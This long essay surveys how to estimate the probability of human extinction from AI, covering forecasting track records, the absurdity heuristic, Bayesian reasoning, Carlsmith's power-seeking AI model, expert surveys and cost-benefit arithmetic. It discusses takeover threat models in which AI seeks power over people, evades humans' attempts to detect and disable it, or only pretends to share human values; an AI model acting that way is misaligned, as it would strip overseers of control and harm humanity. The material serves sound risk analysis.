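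Ridiculed ideas that turned out true are overrepresented in the examples we hear, which is a *selection effect*. Suppose experts ridicule 1,000 ideas and 20 of them turn out to be true. If writers retell only those 20, a reader who has never heard of the other 980 will conclude that ridiculed ideas are almost always true, when only 2% are. Carl Sagan made this point by joking that people laughed at Columbus and the Wright brothers, but also at Bozo the Clown. A reader quoted the joke in a comment on Yudkowsky's essay about the absurdity heuristic.

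Some of the forgotten 980 are very strange. The architect Buckminster Fuller, who popularised the geodesic dome, predicted in an interview that we would send people by radio. He reasoned that atoms have frequencies, as radio waves do. Luu found no accurate predictions in the interview.

Lists of failed apocalypses have the same defect in reverse. They leave out the warnings that came true, because once a disaster has happened, people think of it as history. A list of false alarms would omit, for example, specialists' decades of warnings that the world was unprepared for a pandemic, which governments did little about until Covid arrived.

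### Forecasts that somebody scored

To avoid the selection effect, one has to choose the forecasters first and then count everything they predicted. Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the foundation Open Philanthropy, commissioned such a study from Arb Research. He explains in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* that he picked Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein because they were the "Big Three" of science fiction, famous for their stories rather than for correct predictions. Arb collected about a third of their non-fiction, extracted the predictions about technology and judged which had come true. The results below cover predictions at least 30 years ahead and exclude those too ambiguous to judge. A prediction counted as difficult if it went beyond the trend of its time or was unusually detailed.

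| Writer | All predictions correct | Difficult predictions correct |
|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 of 52 (44%) | 10 of 21 (48%) |
| Clarke | 129 of 277 (47%) | 14 of 24 (58%) |
| Heinlein | 19 of 60 (32%) | 1 of 17 (6%) |

In 1964, Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, and that people would read documents on the screens of their telephones. But he also expected cars to float above the road. Clarke expected robot explorers all over Mars by the early 1980s.

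Of the 62 difficult predictions, 25 (40%) came true. This is the closest thing to a measured success rate for ideas that would have sounded far-fetched at the time. The rate is probably too high for ridiculed ideas in general, because the three writers knew a lot of science and Arb did not record whether anyone ridiculed their predictions. Karnofsky also had a stake in the answer, since he argues that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history and wanted to know whether such long-range claims are worth taking seriously.

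Luu is much harsher. He scored the inventor Ray Kurzweil at 7%, the physicist Michio Kaku at 3% and the consultant Patrick Dixon at 10%. Kurzweil's admirers often cite 86% for the same predictions. Other volunteers graded Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2009 and found about as many hits as misses. For his 2019 predictions, misses outnumbered hits by almost three to one. The gap between 7% and 86% is partly due to how much credit graders give near misses, and Luu complains that Karnofsky gives too much. Luu did find some good forecasters, mostly people with deep knowledge of the field they wrote about. He found that pessimists did no better than optimists, because they made the same mistakes in the opposite direction.

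These futurists rarely stated probabilities, so nobody can check whether they were overconfident. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament avoided this problem by collecting numerical forecasts about dangers to humanity from 169 people. Some were experts in the relevant fields and others were *superforecasters*, people with an excellent record on short-range questions. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*, 38 of the 172 questions now have answers.

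Both groups underestimated AI. In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils. Superforecasters had given this result a 2.3% probability, and experts 8.6%. Across that question and three well-known AI tests, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for experts. AI has since moved on to software tasks that would take a person a working week, which the scored questions do not cover.

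The same people overestimated progress in green technology, so general caution about technology cannot explain the error. The superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the experts' was 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Individual forecasters also did not beat a simple rule of predicting that nothing would change. The rule did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, but anyone who followed it would have missed the progress in AI.

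The tournament does not support Huckins's argument from the pessimists' track record. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on the settled questions and beliefs about existential risk, though with so few questions settled, a modest link could have gone undetected. The next group of questions will be settled in 2030 and includes whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AI with general, human-like intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

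### When the absurdity heuristic fails

Most claims that sound absurd are false, so dismissing them usually works. *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias* (Yudkowsky, 2007) describes three situations in which this heuristic becomes a bias. The first is when we know the underlying laws. Things generally fall down, but someone who can calculate the lift on a helium balloon should trust a calculation that shows it rising. The second is when people keep an impression despite abstract evidence against it, such as a set of careful studies. The third is when we apply the heuristic to the distant future. He thinks it fails there because the surface features of the world change too much over fifty years. The deeper rules do hold, and Yudkowsky points out that none of the twentieth century's surprises violated conservation of energy.

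One of his examples is the inventor Lee de Forest, whom American prosecutors accused of fraud in 1913. They called it absurd to tell investors that the human voice would cross the Atlantic by radio before many years had passed. Engineers sent a voice across in 1915. The jury acquitted de Forest but convicted two of his associates, so an absurd-sounding claim can be true even when the company making it is crooked.

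Yudkowsky goes further and claims that over the last few centuries people who cried "Absurd!" about the future did worse than if they had said "I don't know". Several readers doubted this, and one objected that he was judging from a self-selected sample. A standard scoring rule shows what his claim requires. The rule charges a forecaster −ln(*q*), where *q* is the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. "I don't know", taken as 50%, costs 0.69 whatever happens. If "absurd" means a probability of 1%, it costs 0.01 when the idea is false and 4.6 when it is true. The two strategies break even when the share *s* of "absurd" ideas that come true satisfies

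4.6*s* + 0.01(1 − *s*) = 0.69

which gives *s* ≈ 15%. So Yudkowsky is right only if more than about one in seven of the ideas that people dismissed came true. For everything anybody has ever laughed at, perpetual-motion machines included, that is hard to believe. For serious predictions about technology decades ahead it is quite possible, given that 40% of the difficult predictions in Arb's study succeeded.

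*Heuristics That Almost Always Work* (Alexander, 2022) explains why people keep such rules even where the exceptions matter most. Its opening story is about a security guard at a pillow shop that nobody wants to rob. Each time he checks a noise, it is the wind, so he stops checking. His rule is right 99.9% of the time, but following it makes him useless, because his employer pays him for the rare night when it is wrong.

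Counting correct answers favors people who dismiss every warning. Suppose a guard hears 1,000 noises, one of which is a robber. If he always says "wind", he is right 999 times. A colleague who gets up to look might catch the robber but mistake the wind for one five times, so he would be right only 995 times. The first guard has the higher score even though he missed the only robber. A commentator who calls every new danger hype can build an excellent record the same way, and if ten commentators do it, the public may think ten experts have examined the evidence when none has.

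Alexander doesn't conclude that we should investigate everything. *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition* defends his mockery of Neom, a Saudi plan for a building as tall as One World Trade Center and as long as Ireland, after a critic asked whether he was guilty of absurdity bias. He replied that every argument eventually relies on judging something absurd, because anyone who questions every assumption never reaches a conclusion. He could calculate that the building would cost ten times its budget, but this would assume that the Saudis had no secret way to build ten times more cheaply, and he could justify that assumption only by calling the alternative absurd.

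He therefore looks for ways to tell when his sense of the absurd is wrong. One is to write down predictions and check them. If things he gives a 1% chance happen a third of the time, he is dismissing ideas too quickly. Another is to ask why a claim has come to his attention. A claim that a random number between one and a million will be 282,058 needs no investigation if nobody had a reason to pick that number. Neom deserved some thought because a government was paying for it, although Alexander could easily explain the spending by a vain ruler whose advisers were afraid to object.

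For extinction by AI, that question leads back to the dispute over the motives of the people who warn of it. Alexander admits he dislikes this kind of reasoning because it explains why people hold a belief without examining whether it is true. Such reasoning can show that a claim is worth investigating, but it is a poor substitute for the investigation itself.

### How much ridicule should lower a probability

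Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows what has to be known. Let *p* be the probability of an idea before anybody reacts to it. Let *a* be the share of true ideas that people ridicule and *b* the share of false ones. Once people have ridiculed the idea, its probability is

*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

Suppose 100 of 1,000 ideas are true, so *p* is 10%, and people ridicule 30% of the true ideas and 90% of the false ones. They would ridicule 30 true ideas and 810 false ones, so about 3.6% of the ridiculed ideas would be true. If people were better judges and ridiculed only 0.9% of the true ideas, a ratio of 1 to 100, that share would fall to about 0.1%. These numbers are illustrative. For a given *p*, only the ratio of *a* to *b* affects the result, as the table shows.

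| Ratio of *a* to *b* | Starting from 10% | Starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 10% | 1% |
| 1 to 3 | 3.6% | 0.3% |
| 1 to 10 | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| 1 to 100 | 0.1% | 0.01% |

Nobody has measured how often ideas dismissed as absurd turn out true. To do so, a researcher would need a list of ideas drawn up before anyone knew the outcome and a record of who had ridiculed each one. Arb had such a list but no record of the ridicule.

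Across ideas of every kind, it is believable that true ones are ridiculed at a hundredth the rate of false ones, a ratio of 1 to 100, because most true ideas are dull and nobody laughs at them. But people tend to laugh at strange ideas whether they are true or false, so an idea that already sounds strange should be compared with other strange ideas. Among predictions of radically new technology, a ratio of 1 to 100 would mean that critics almost never ridicule the ones that succeed. Even allowing for the selection effect, that is hard to accept, because critics ridiculed predictions of aircraft, moon rockets and atomic power. A ratio between 1 to 2 and 1 to 10 seems more plausible for this class, though that is a guess.

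The ratio should also depend on who is ridiculing the idea and whether they have examined it. The editorial writer who mocked Goddard had not understood the physics, so the mockery was very weak evidence. Rutherford's opinion deserved much more weight, but it was still wrong. Agreement among critics adds less evidence than it seems to. If ten critics examined an idea independently and the ratio for each was 1 to 3, together they would reduce its odds by a factor of 3¹⁰, or about 59,000. If all ten were repeating one rule of thumb, the factor would still be 3.

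It is also easy to count strangeness twice, by starting at 10% partly because the idea sounds outlandish and then lowering the figure because other people find it outlandish. Ridicule should change an estimate only to the extent that the critics know something the estimate left out. For example, people can weigh Xing's point about failed experiments directly, whether or not he finds the danger laughable.

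Heaven says he sees no route to extinction outside apocalyptic fiction, which is closer to dismissing the risk purely because it sounds absurd. Resemblance to fiction is weak evidence either way, because novelists have imagined so many futures, and some of them came true. The year before Rutherford called atomic power moonshine, Szilard had read about atomic bombs in a 1914 novel by H. G. Wells.

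At a ratio of 1 to 3, general ridicule would lower Hubinger's 10% to about 3.6%. The drop would be smaller if he had already allowed for how strange the idea sounds. Most of the disagreement between him and the sceptics must therefore be about the 10% itself, which we can't estimate from the history of ridicule.

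## Estimating the probability of something that has never happened

An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire by counting houses and past fires. This method doesn't work for human extinction, which has never happened and would leave no one alive to record it.

A long record of survival is also less reassuring than it looks. Imagine 1,000 inhabited planets, each with a 10% chance per century of a disaster that kills everyone. After ten centuries, about 350 of them still have people. Historians on those planets see a thousand years without an extinction, the same record they would see on a planet that was never in danger. The physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom partly solved this problem in 2005. If natural disasters often destroyed planets, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before a disaster had time to strike. The Earth formed fairly late,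 so such disasters are probably rare. But this reasoning covers only dangers that have existed for billions of years, so it can't be applied to a new one like AI.

A number for extinction by AI therefore has to come from an argument or from somebody's judgement.

### Multiplying the steps of an argument

The best-known attempt to derive a probability from an argument is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021). Joseph Carlsmith, then an analyst at Open Philanthropy, divided the case for worry into six claims about the period up to 2070. He estimated the probability of each claim, assuming the earlier ones were true, and multiplied the six numbers to get a probability of about 5% that all six are true.

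In 2023, a group of superforecasters answered the same questions for Good Judgment, a forecasting company. Carlsmith published their medians in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*

| Claim, assuming all the claims above it | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| People can build and afford AI that plans, understands power and beats the best humans at important tasks | 65% | 80% |
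| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% |
| Versions that won't seek power over people are much harder to build than attractive versions that will | 40% | 58% |
| Some systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six | 5% | 0.2% |

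The totals differ by a factor of about 25 because the superforecasters mostly expected people to prevent the trouble or contain it. The last three rows multiply to 25% for Carlsmith and 0.5% for the superforecasters. The superforecasters thought it *more* likely than Carlsmith did that the world would get AI that is both tempting and dangerous. The first three rows multiply to 42% for them and 21% for him.

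Part of that gap is about values. Carlsmith thinks the final claim is largely a matter of ethics, and he sees less reason to defer to forecasters on ethics. If we count a permanent loss of power as an existential catastrophe by definition, the last row is unnecessary, and the totals become 5.4% and 0.5%.

Carlsmith didn't claim much precision. When he assigned low and high probabilities to the claims, the overall probability ranged from about 1% to 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. By May 2022, he had raised that estimate to more than 10%. He also warned that the people he talks to most about AI are friends and colleagues who are unusually worried about it.

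When the superforecasters estimated the probability of the whole scenario directly, their median was 1%, five times the figure from multiplying their median answers for each step. Some of the difference may arise because the product of several medians need not equal the median of the forecasters' individual products. But people also tend to give lower totals when they go through a scenario in steps.

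Most people hesitate to assign 99% to a step in an argument, so they say 80%. Five steps at 80% multiply to 33%, and ten to 11%, so anyone can make a scenario look unlikely by breaking it into enough steps. Yudkowsky calls this the *multiple-stage fallacy*. *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* explains the three mistakes he has in mind: avoiding extreme probabilities, forgetting that other paths may lead to the same outcome, and failing to revise later steps enough after assuming the earlier ones.

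Failing to revise the probabilities after each failure can make an estimate far too low. Suppose a disaster happens only if five safeguards all fail. There is a 50% chance that we live in a careless world, where each safeguard fails 90% of the time, and a 50% chance that we live in a careful one, where each fails 10% of the time. If we don't know which world we live in, each safeguard has a 50% chance of failing. Multiplying those chances gives about 3%, but the right answer is about 30%, because once the first safeguard has failed, we are probably in the careless world, where the others are likely to fail too.

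In a review of Soares and Yudkowsky's book, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog multiplied the probabilities of five steps and got 2.6%. He gave a 70% chance that ordinary training would make powerful AI safe and, if it did not, a 70% chance that better methods would. His critic, an alignment researcher at the institute Soares runs, thinks he made all three of the mistakes Yudkowsky describes. Bentham's Bulldog replies that he explicitly assumed each time that the earlier steps had failed, and that people also make the opposite error of forgetting to multiply. He is right that a conclusion with many conditions deserves some doubt. But the failure of ordinary training would be a sign that the problem was hard, so it is odd that he is just as confident in the methods that come next.

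The same trick can exaggerate a danger. In the critic's own example, someone asks whether humanity will survive AI in 2026, then in 2027, and so on for a century, and answers 99% each time. Together, those answers imply a 63% chance of doom.

### Ways to survive and ways to fail

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, a paper in the journal *Philosophy of AI*, work from the other direction. Their argument has only two premises: AI will become extremely powerful, and if it does, it will destroy humanity. They then ask how either premise could turn out false, and describe four ways:

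- Scientific obstacles stop AI from becoming powerful enough.
- Humanity bans the research.
- Powerful AI has goals that lead it to leave people alone.
- People can reliably detect and disable any AI that wants to destroy them.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. If each has a 50% chance of working when the ones before it have failed, the probability of destruction is 6.25%. At 90% each, it is 0.01%, and at 10% each, it is 66%. The three philosophers think all four face serious difficulties, so they reject the 90% estimates and conclude that the risk is at least about 5%.

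They offer a simple, useful check for optimists. Someone who is 80% sure that extremely powerful AI will never exist still has to be at least 75% sure that people could live safely alongside it, or the risk will exceed 5%. Their 5% is not comparable with Hubinger's 10%, because they consider the next few thousand years rather than the next ten. They also count a drastic, lasting fall in population, or a world where people can no longer make meaningful choices, as destruction.

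Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge that their approach moves the burden of proof to the sceptics, who must explain how humanity will survive. This also affects the estimate. A reader who knows nothing about AI and answers 50% to every question will get different results depending only on how the questions are structured. Cappelen and colleagues' four questions give him a 6.25% chance of destruction, and Carlsmith's six give him 1.6%. If somebody instead describes six independent ways for AI to destroy humanity, any one of which would be enough, he gets 98.4%.

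*Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* contrasts Carlsmith's model, in which all six conditions must hold for a catastrophe to occur, with Soares's view that any one of several conditions could cause it. In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022), posted under the name So8res, Soares argues that most possible futures end in ruin and that humanity must steer a narrow course to avoid it. He puts the chance of ruin in our lifetimes above 90%. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he agrees that the risk by 2070 is at least 5% but considers that number much too low.

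Counting more routes to a catastrophe raises its total probability. If five independent routes each have a 10% chance, the chance that at least one occurs is 41%. But the routes to an AI catastrophe are unlikely to be independent, because one good method of alignment might close several of them at once. Someone who lists many overlapping routes, gives each a few per cent and combines them as if they were independent will get too high a total, which is the multiple-stage mistake in reverse.

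Carlsmith accepts part of the objection. He treats his 5% as a lower bound because power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe even if not all six claims are true, and he would add a percentage point or two for such cases. *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* goes further and objects to treating survival as the default. The reviewer thinks people should ask how humanity could reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. That makes the estimate higher, because humanity could survive one dangerous period and then face another.

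This arithmetic can't improve the judgements that go into it. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, lists places where the usual argument depends on a quantity nobody has measured. For example, pessimists argue that people can't give an AI exactly human values. Grace replies that people don't share exactly the same values either, so the question is how close an AI has to get. Yudkowsky has argued that leaving out a single value, such as the dislike of boredom, could ruin the future. Grace compares this to saying that human faces are fragile because a face without a nose looks wrong, and points out that AI systems trained on photographs of faces almost never leave out the nose.

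Her comparison shows that a system can learn a complicated pattern from examples, but not that it will *want* what it has learned people want. Grace accepts that an AI that only pretended to share our values would be a separate problem. This whole dispute falls within the third row of Carlsmith's table, where he estimated 40% and the superforecasters estimated 58%.

### Allowing for a mistaken argument

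Some estimates are so low that the likeliest way for them to be wrong is a mistake in the reasoning. *Model uncertainty* is the chance that the argument behind a probability estimate is itself mistaken. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to allow for it. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the event that the argument is sound. Then

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) P(not *A*)

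where P(*X* | *A*) means the probability of *X* if *A* is true. A safety report gives only P(*X* | *A*).

Suppose a report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. The report looks solid, so we give it only a 1-in-1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw. Catastrophe is unlikely even if the report is flawed, so we put the chance of catastrophe in that case at 1 in 1,000 too. The chance that the report is sound and catastrophe happens is then about one in a billion, while the chance that the report is flawed and catastrophe happens is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

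A 1-in-1,000 chance of a flaw is a low estimate for the report. Ord and his colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get 1–2% of drug doses wrong, even though a miscalculation can kill a patient.

Uncertainty about an argument can raise or lower the estimated probability of a danger. The chance that the argument is mistaken raises a one-in-a-billion estimate, because almost any other answer would be higher, but it lowers a very high estimate.

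Physicists faced this problem in 1942, when Edward Teller suggested that the heat of an atomic bomb could make nitrogen in the air fuse, releasing more heat and igniting the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe and others calculated that the burning gas would lose energy as radiation faster than fusion could replace it. The first bomb was tested in July 1945. A year later, Teller and two colleagues set out the calculation in a report. They again found that the atmosphere would not ignite, but they recommended further work because the argument was complex and had too little experimental support.

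If the physicists' argument was sound, the danger was practically zero, so the risk they took in 1945 was almost entirely that they had missed something.

On 1 March 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo in the Pacific. Its designers at Los Alamos expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died. Ord and colleagues classify the error, often called a miscalculation, as a failure of the model. The designers had left out the reactions of lithium-7, one of the bomb's ingredients, which turned out to supply most of the energy, so rechecking their arithmetic would not have revealed the problem.

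Castle Bravo shows that experts at the same laboratory, working on a related problem with lives at stake, could overlook a decisive reaction. But it doesn't show that the atmosphere calculation was equally fragile. Castle Bravo's designers were trying to predict the most likely yield, whereas Teller and his colleagues deliberately made assumptions that exaggerated the danger, so only a larger mistake would have overturned their conclusion.

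Particle colliders are the other standard case. Before an American collider called RHIC opened, a safety study estimated the risk that it would destroy the Earth by creating a strange form of matter at less than two in a billion per year. The study's argument had about 30 steps. Even a 1-in-10,000 chance of error at each step would mean a 0.3% chance that something was wrong, far larger than the reported risk. When RHIC had been running for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out an actual error. The argument relied partly on the Earth's survival so far, but ignored the fact that nobody would be here to observe the Earth if it had been destroyed. Their corrected estimate was even lower, less than one in a trillion per year, so a flawed safety argument can still reach the right conclusion.

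Some people worried that CERN's Large Hadron Collider would make a black hole that swallowed the planet. The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano answered with several layers of argument. Such a black hole should evaporate at once. If it did not evaporate, it would be a special danger only if it could quickly lose its electric charge, and known physics suggests that it could not. Even if it could, any black hole able to consume the Earth quickly would also have consumed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Ord and colleagues praise this structure because each argument still applies if the one before it fails.

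According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano also spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at a conference in Oxford. That can only be the chance of disaster assuming the physics is right. Suppose there were a one-in-a-billion chance that the argument was wrong and, if it was, a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster. The total probability would then be about 10⁻¹⁸, which is 10²² times his figure.

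Ord and his colleagues worked out what the collider's supporters would need to show. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths, and 6.5 billion people were at stake, the total risk of disaster had to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. If the safety argument had a 1-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster if it was flawed had to be below 0.15%. They found no good argument for a number that low and asked for more work before CERN went ahead. CERN started the machine in 2008, and it has done no harm.

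One objection is that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues reply that no known mechanism connects the pencil to a catastrophe, so not dropping it is just as likely to cause one, and the two risks cancel out. They also apply their formula to their own method. Even if there is a 90% chance that the method is wrong, the report's one-in-a-billion estimate should still rise to about one in 10 million.

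For AI, the formula is most useful for correcting people who are very sure of the outcome. A sceptic might consider extinction by AI impossible and be 90% confident in his reasons. If he would put the risk at 5% if those reasons were wrong, his overall estimate should be 0.5%, not zero. A pessimist might have an argument that puts the risk at 95%, but be only 60% confident in it. If he would otherwise say 5%, his estimate should fall to 59%. Hubinger's 10% would hardly change unless he strongly doubted his argument.

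The weakness is the term P(*X* | not *A*). Physicists can at least list what would have to be true for a flaw in the collider argument to matter, but asking how likely extinction from AI is if an argument fails is nearly the same as asking the original question.

### Asking people

If arguments don't settle the probability, one can ask people who have thought about it and take the median answer. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament did this with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. It defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people remaining alive. The median probability of extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among experts on AI. For an AI catastrophe that would kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were 2.1% and 12%, respectively.

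Scott Alexander notes in *The Extinction Tournament* that participants rated AI the most likely cause of extinction, perhaps because it could hunt down survivors, which a virus can't do. He had previously estimated a 33% chance that AI would cause extinction. He adds that Ord's 16% estimate for existential catastrophe from all causes is 16 times the superforecasters' total for extinction and about 2.5 times the experts'. Part of the gap exists because Ord also counts catastrophes that leave people alive.

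The organisers had hoped that the groups would persuade each other, but the groups' views barely changed. One participant, commenting on Carlsmith's article about the superforecasters, said that his group did almost no arguing and that much less effort went into the estimates than readers assume. Carlsmith changed his mind only a little after reading the superforecasters' reasons. He found their written arguments unconvincing, and they have only a short record of forecasting decades ahead, but he took their lower estimates as some evidence that he was too worried.

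The Forecasting Research Institute then studied why the two camps keep disagreeing. It had 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were not discuss the question for weeks. The worried group's median estimate of the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. Neither group's estimate changed much. The institute also looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers would change somebody's mind. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the worried group's cruxes were mostly about alignment research, while the sceptics' were mostly about lethal technologies and demonstrations that AI seeks power harmfully. Evidence that would change one group's estimate would therefore often not affect the other's. Even one of the best questions that would be settled by 2030 was expected to narrow the gap by only about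 one percentage point.

The groups' estimates were much closer for the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that AI would eventually cause extinction, a large fall in population or widespread misery. Much of their disagreement is therefore about how soon this would happen. With only 22 people, the exact medians mean little, but the difference between 0.12% and 20% is too large to be due to who happened to take part.

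The largest sample comes from AI Impacts, Grace's research group. In 2023 it surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals, about 15% of those it contacted. Some were asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median answer was 5%. Others were asked for the probability of the same outcome specifically because of "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", and their median answer was 10%.

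Those answers can't all be right, because losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction or disempowerment, and it can't be more likely than all the ways combined. Each respondent saw only one version of the question, so nobody contradicted themselves. Apparently, mentioning loss of control brought a vivid possibility to mind and doubled the typical answer, which is as large a change as many serious arguments could produce.

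| People asked | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction by AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction by AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2023 | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 | 1% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment from AI advances, no date | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | The same, through inability to control AI | 10% |

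Single opinions from famous people need even more care. On 9 September 2026, the day after Hubinger's post, the BBC's *Newsnight* interviewed Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* quotes him as saying that "nobody knows how to estimate it" but that 10% within a decade seemed "not an unreasonable estimate". Hinton was judging a number that somebody else had proposed, though headlines treated him as a second expert arriving at 10%. Someone who thinks nobody can estimate the risk might also find 3% or 30% "not unreasonable". Hinton has told CNN that anyone who gives such probabilities is making a wild guess from gut feeling.

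### Whether the numbers deserve any weight

Narayanan and Kapoor extend Hinton's doubt in *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024). They argue that a probability can come from past cases, a well-tested theory or personal judgement. Extinction by AI has no past cases, and no theory predicts it as the laws of motion predict an asteroid's path. That leaves personal judgement, which they think is too weak to justify government restrictions on what people may do. They add that nobody can measure a forecaster's skill at judging rare events.

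They are right that such small probabilities are hard to measure. Suppose a forecaster gives a 0.1% chance to each of a hundred independent events that each have a true chance of 1%. There is a 37% chance that none of them happens, in which case he will look better than a colleague who correctly said 1%. The tournament's estimates of 0.38% and 3% have the same problem, and no existing track record can show which group is closer to the truth.

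But a government that refuses to use a number still has to decide what to do. As Carlsmith says, our actions often express bets about the future even if nobody writes down a forecast. A legislature that leaves AI alone is betting that the risk is small or that nothing useful can be done. Numbers can also help people find where they disagree. Without his table, Carlsmith and the superforecasters might have gone on debating how capable AI will become, when they mainly disagreed about whether people would contain it. So Narayanan and Kapoor have a good case against any policy that makes sense at a 10% risk but not at 1%, and a weaker case against policies that make sense at both.

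Heidy Khlaaf objects that the claims can't be tested. "Scientific claims require falsifiability precisely to avoid the nature of religious arguments," she told CNN in a report carried by Scripps News. A flat prediction that AI will kill everyone by 2036 passes her test, since anyone alive in 2037 will know it was false. A claim that the probability is 10% fails the test, because humanity's survival would be only weak evidence against it. If someone starts with equal confidence in 10% and 0.1%, and humanity survives the period, her confidence in the 10% should fall only from 50% to about 47%.

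The steps of an argument are often easier to test than its conclusion. Researchers can check whether training produces systems that seek power, whether people deploy them anyway, and whether anyone contains the damage. Khlaaf's complaint is therefore much stronger against Soares's appeal to methods beyond human imagination than against Carlsmith's six claims. It also applies to confident reassurance, because no number of safe years can prove that AI will never end humanity.

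Philip Ball and Paris Marx object to the people who supply the numbers. Ball thinks the real counter-argument is about the framing, not the probabilities. In his view, the industry has spent years promoting a myth of brilliant men whose creations nobody else can understand, and journalists now assume that the people who build AI know best what it will do. Coxon anticipated such distrust and wrote that his warning was "not a marketing stunt", but that denial is poor evidence either way.

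Ball's point about expertise applies strongly to Carlsmith's table. An AI engineer may know better than most people how hard it is to build a safe system, but has no special knowledge of how governments, armies and the public would respond after a trillion dollars of damage. The rows about that response account for the difference between 5% and 0.2%. The insiders are also a selected group, because people who fear AI are more likely to take jobs in AI safety.

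However, some of these numbers come from people outside the AI industry. Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak more freely about the dangers. Most superforecasters have no career in AI to protect, and in the study of Carlsmith's claims they disagreed sharply with him even though his employer was paying for the study. Someone who ignores AI companies and AI experts and trusts only the tournament's superforecasters would still put the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 at about 1 in 260.

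## Weighing a small probability against an enormous loss

People pay to avoid much smaller harms that are much less likely than one in 260. The usual way to compare such risks is by *expected loss*, the size of a loss multiplied by its probability.

Suppose a safety programme would cut by 1 in 100,000 the chance that something kills all 340 million people in the United States. The programme would save 3,400 lives in expectation (340 million divided by 100,000). American agencies value a life at roughly $10 million when they judge safety rules, which makes the programme worth up to $34 billion. That sum leaves out people in other countries and everyone not yet born.

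Economists estimate the $10 million figure from what people accept or pay when facing small risks, such as the extra pay that workers demand for dangerous jobs or the money people spend on smoke alarms and bicycle helmets. It is not a price at which anyone would sell their life. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk of death, they would pay $10 million in total to prevent one expected death. The $34 billion programme would cost each American $100 and remove a 1-in-100,000 risk, which also works out to $10 million per expected death prevented.

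An airbag rule that saves 3,400 lives in expectation will save about 3,400 lives, whereas this programme has a 0.001% chance of saving 340 million people and a 99.999% chance of saving nobody. The two are equally good if judged by expected loss, and much of the dispute about tiny probabilities is over whether to judge them that way.

### What present lives alone would justify

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply this method to events that would kill at least 5 billion people. They use Ord's estimates for the next hundred years, which are 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war. Together they imply a 17% risk per century, or about 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. An average American would then have about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in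 a car accident.

They propose a package of measures that includes vaccine research, monitoring of wastewater for new germs, arms control and research on AI safety. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to cut the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. Since such a catastrophe would kill at least five in nine people, the package would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million a life, the lowest official figure, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. The benefit might come only at the end of the decade, so they discount it by 7% a year, which leaves $646 billion. About 80% of that, or $517 billion, would go to Americans already alive, which is still more than the package would cost.

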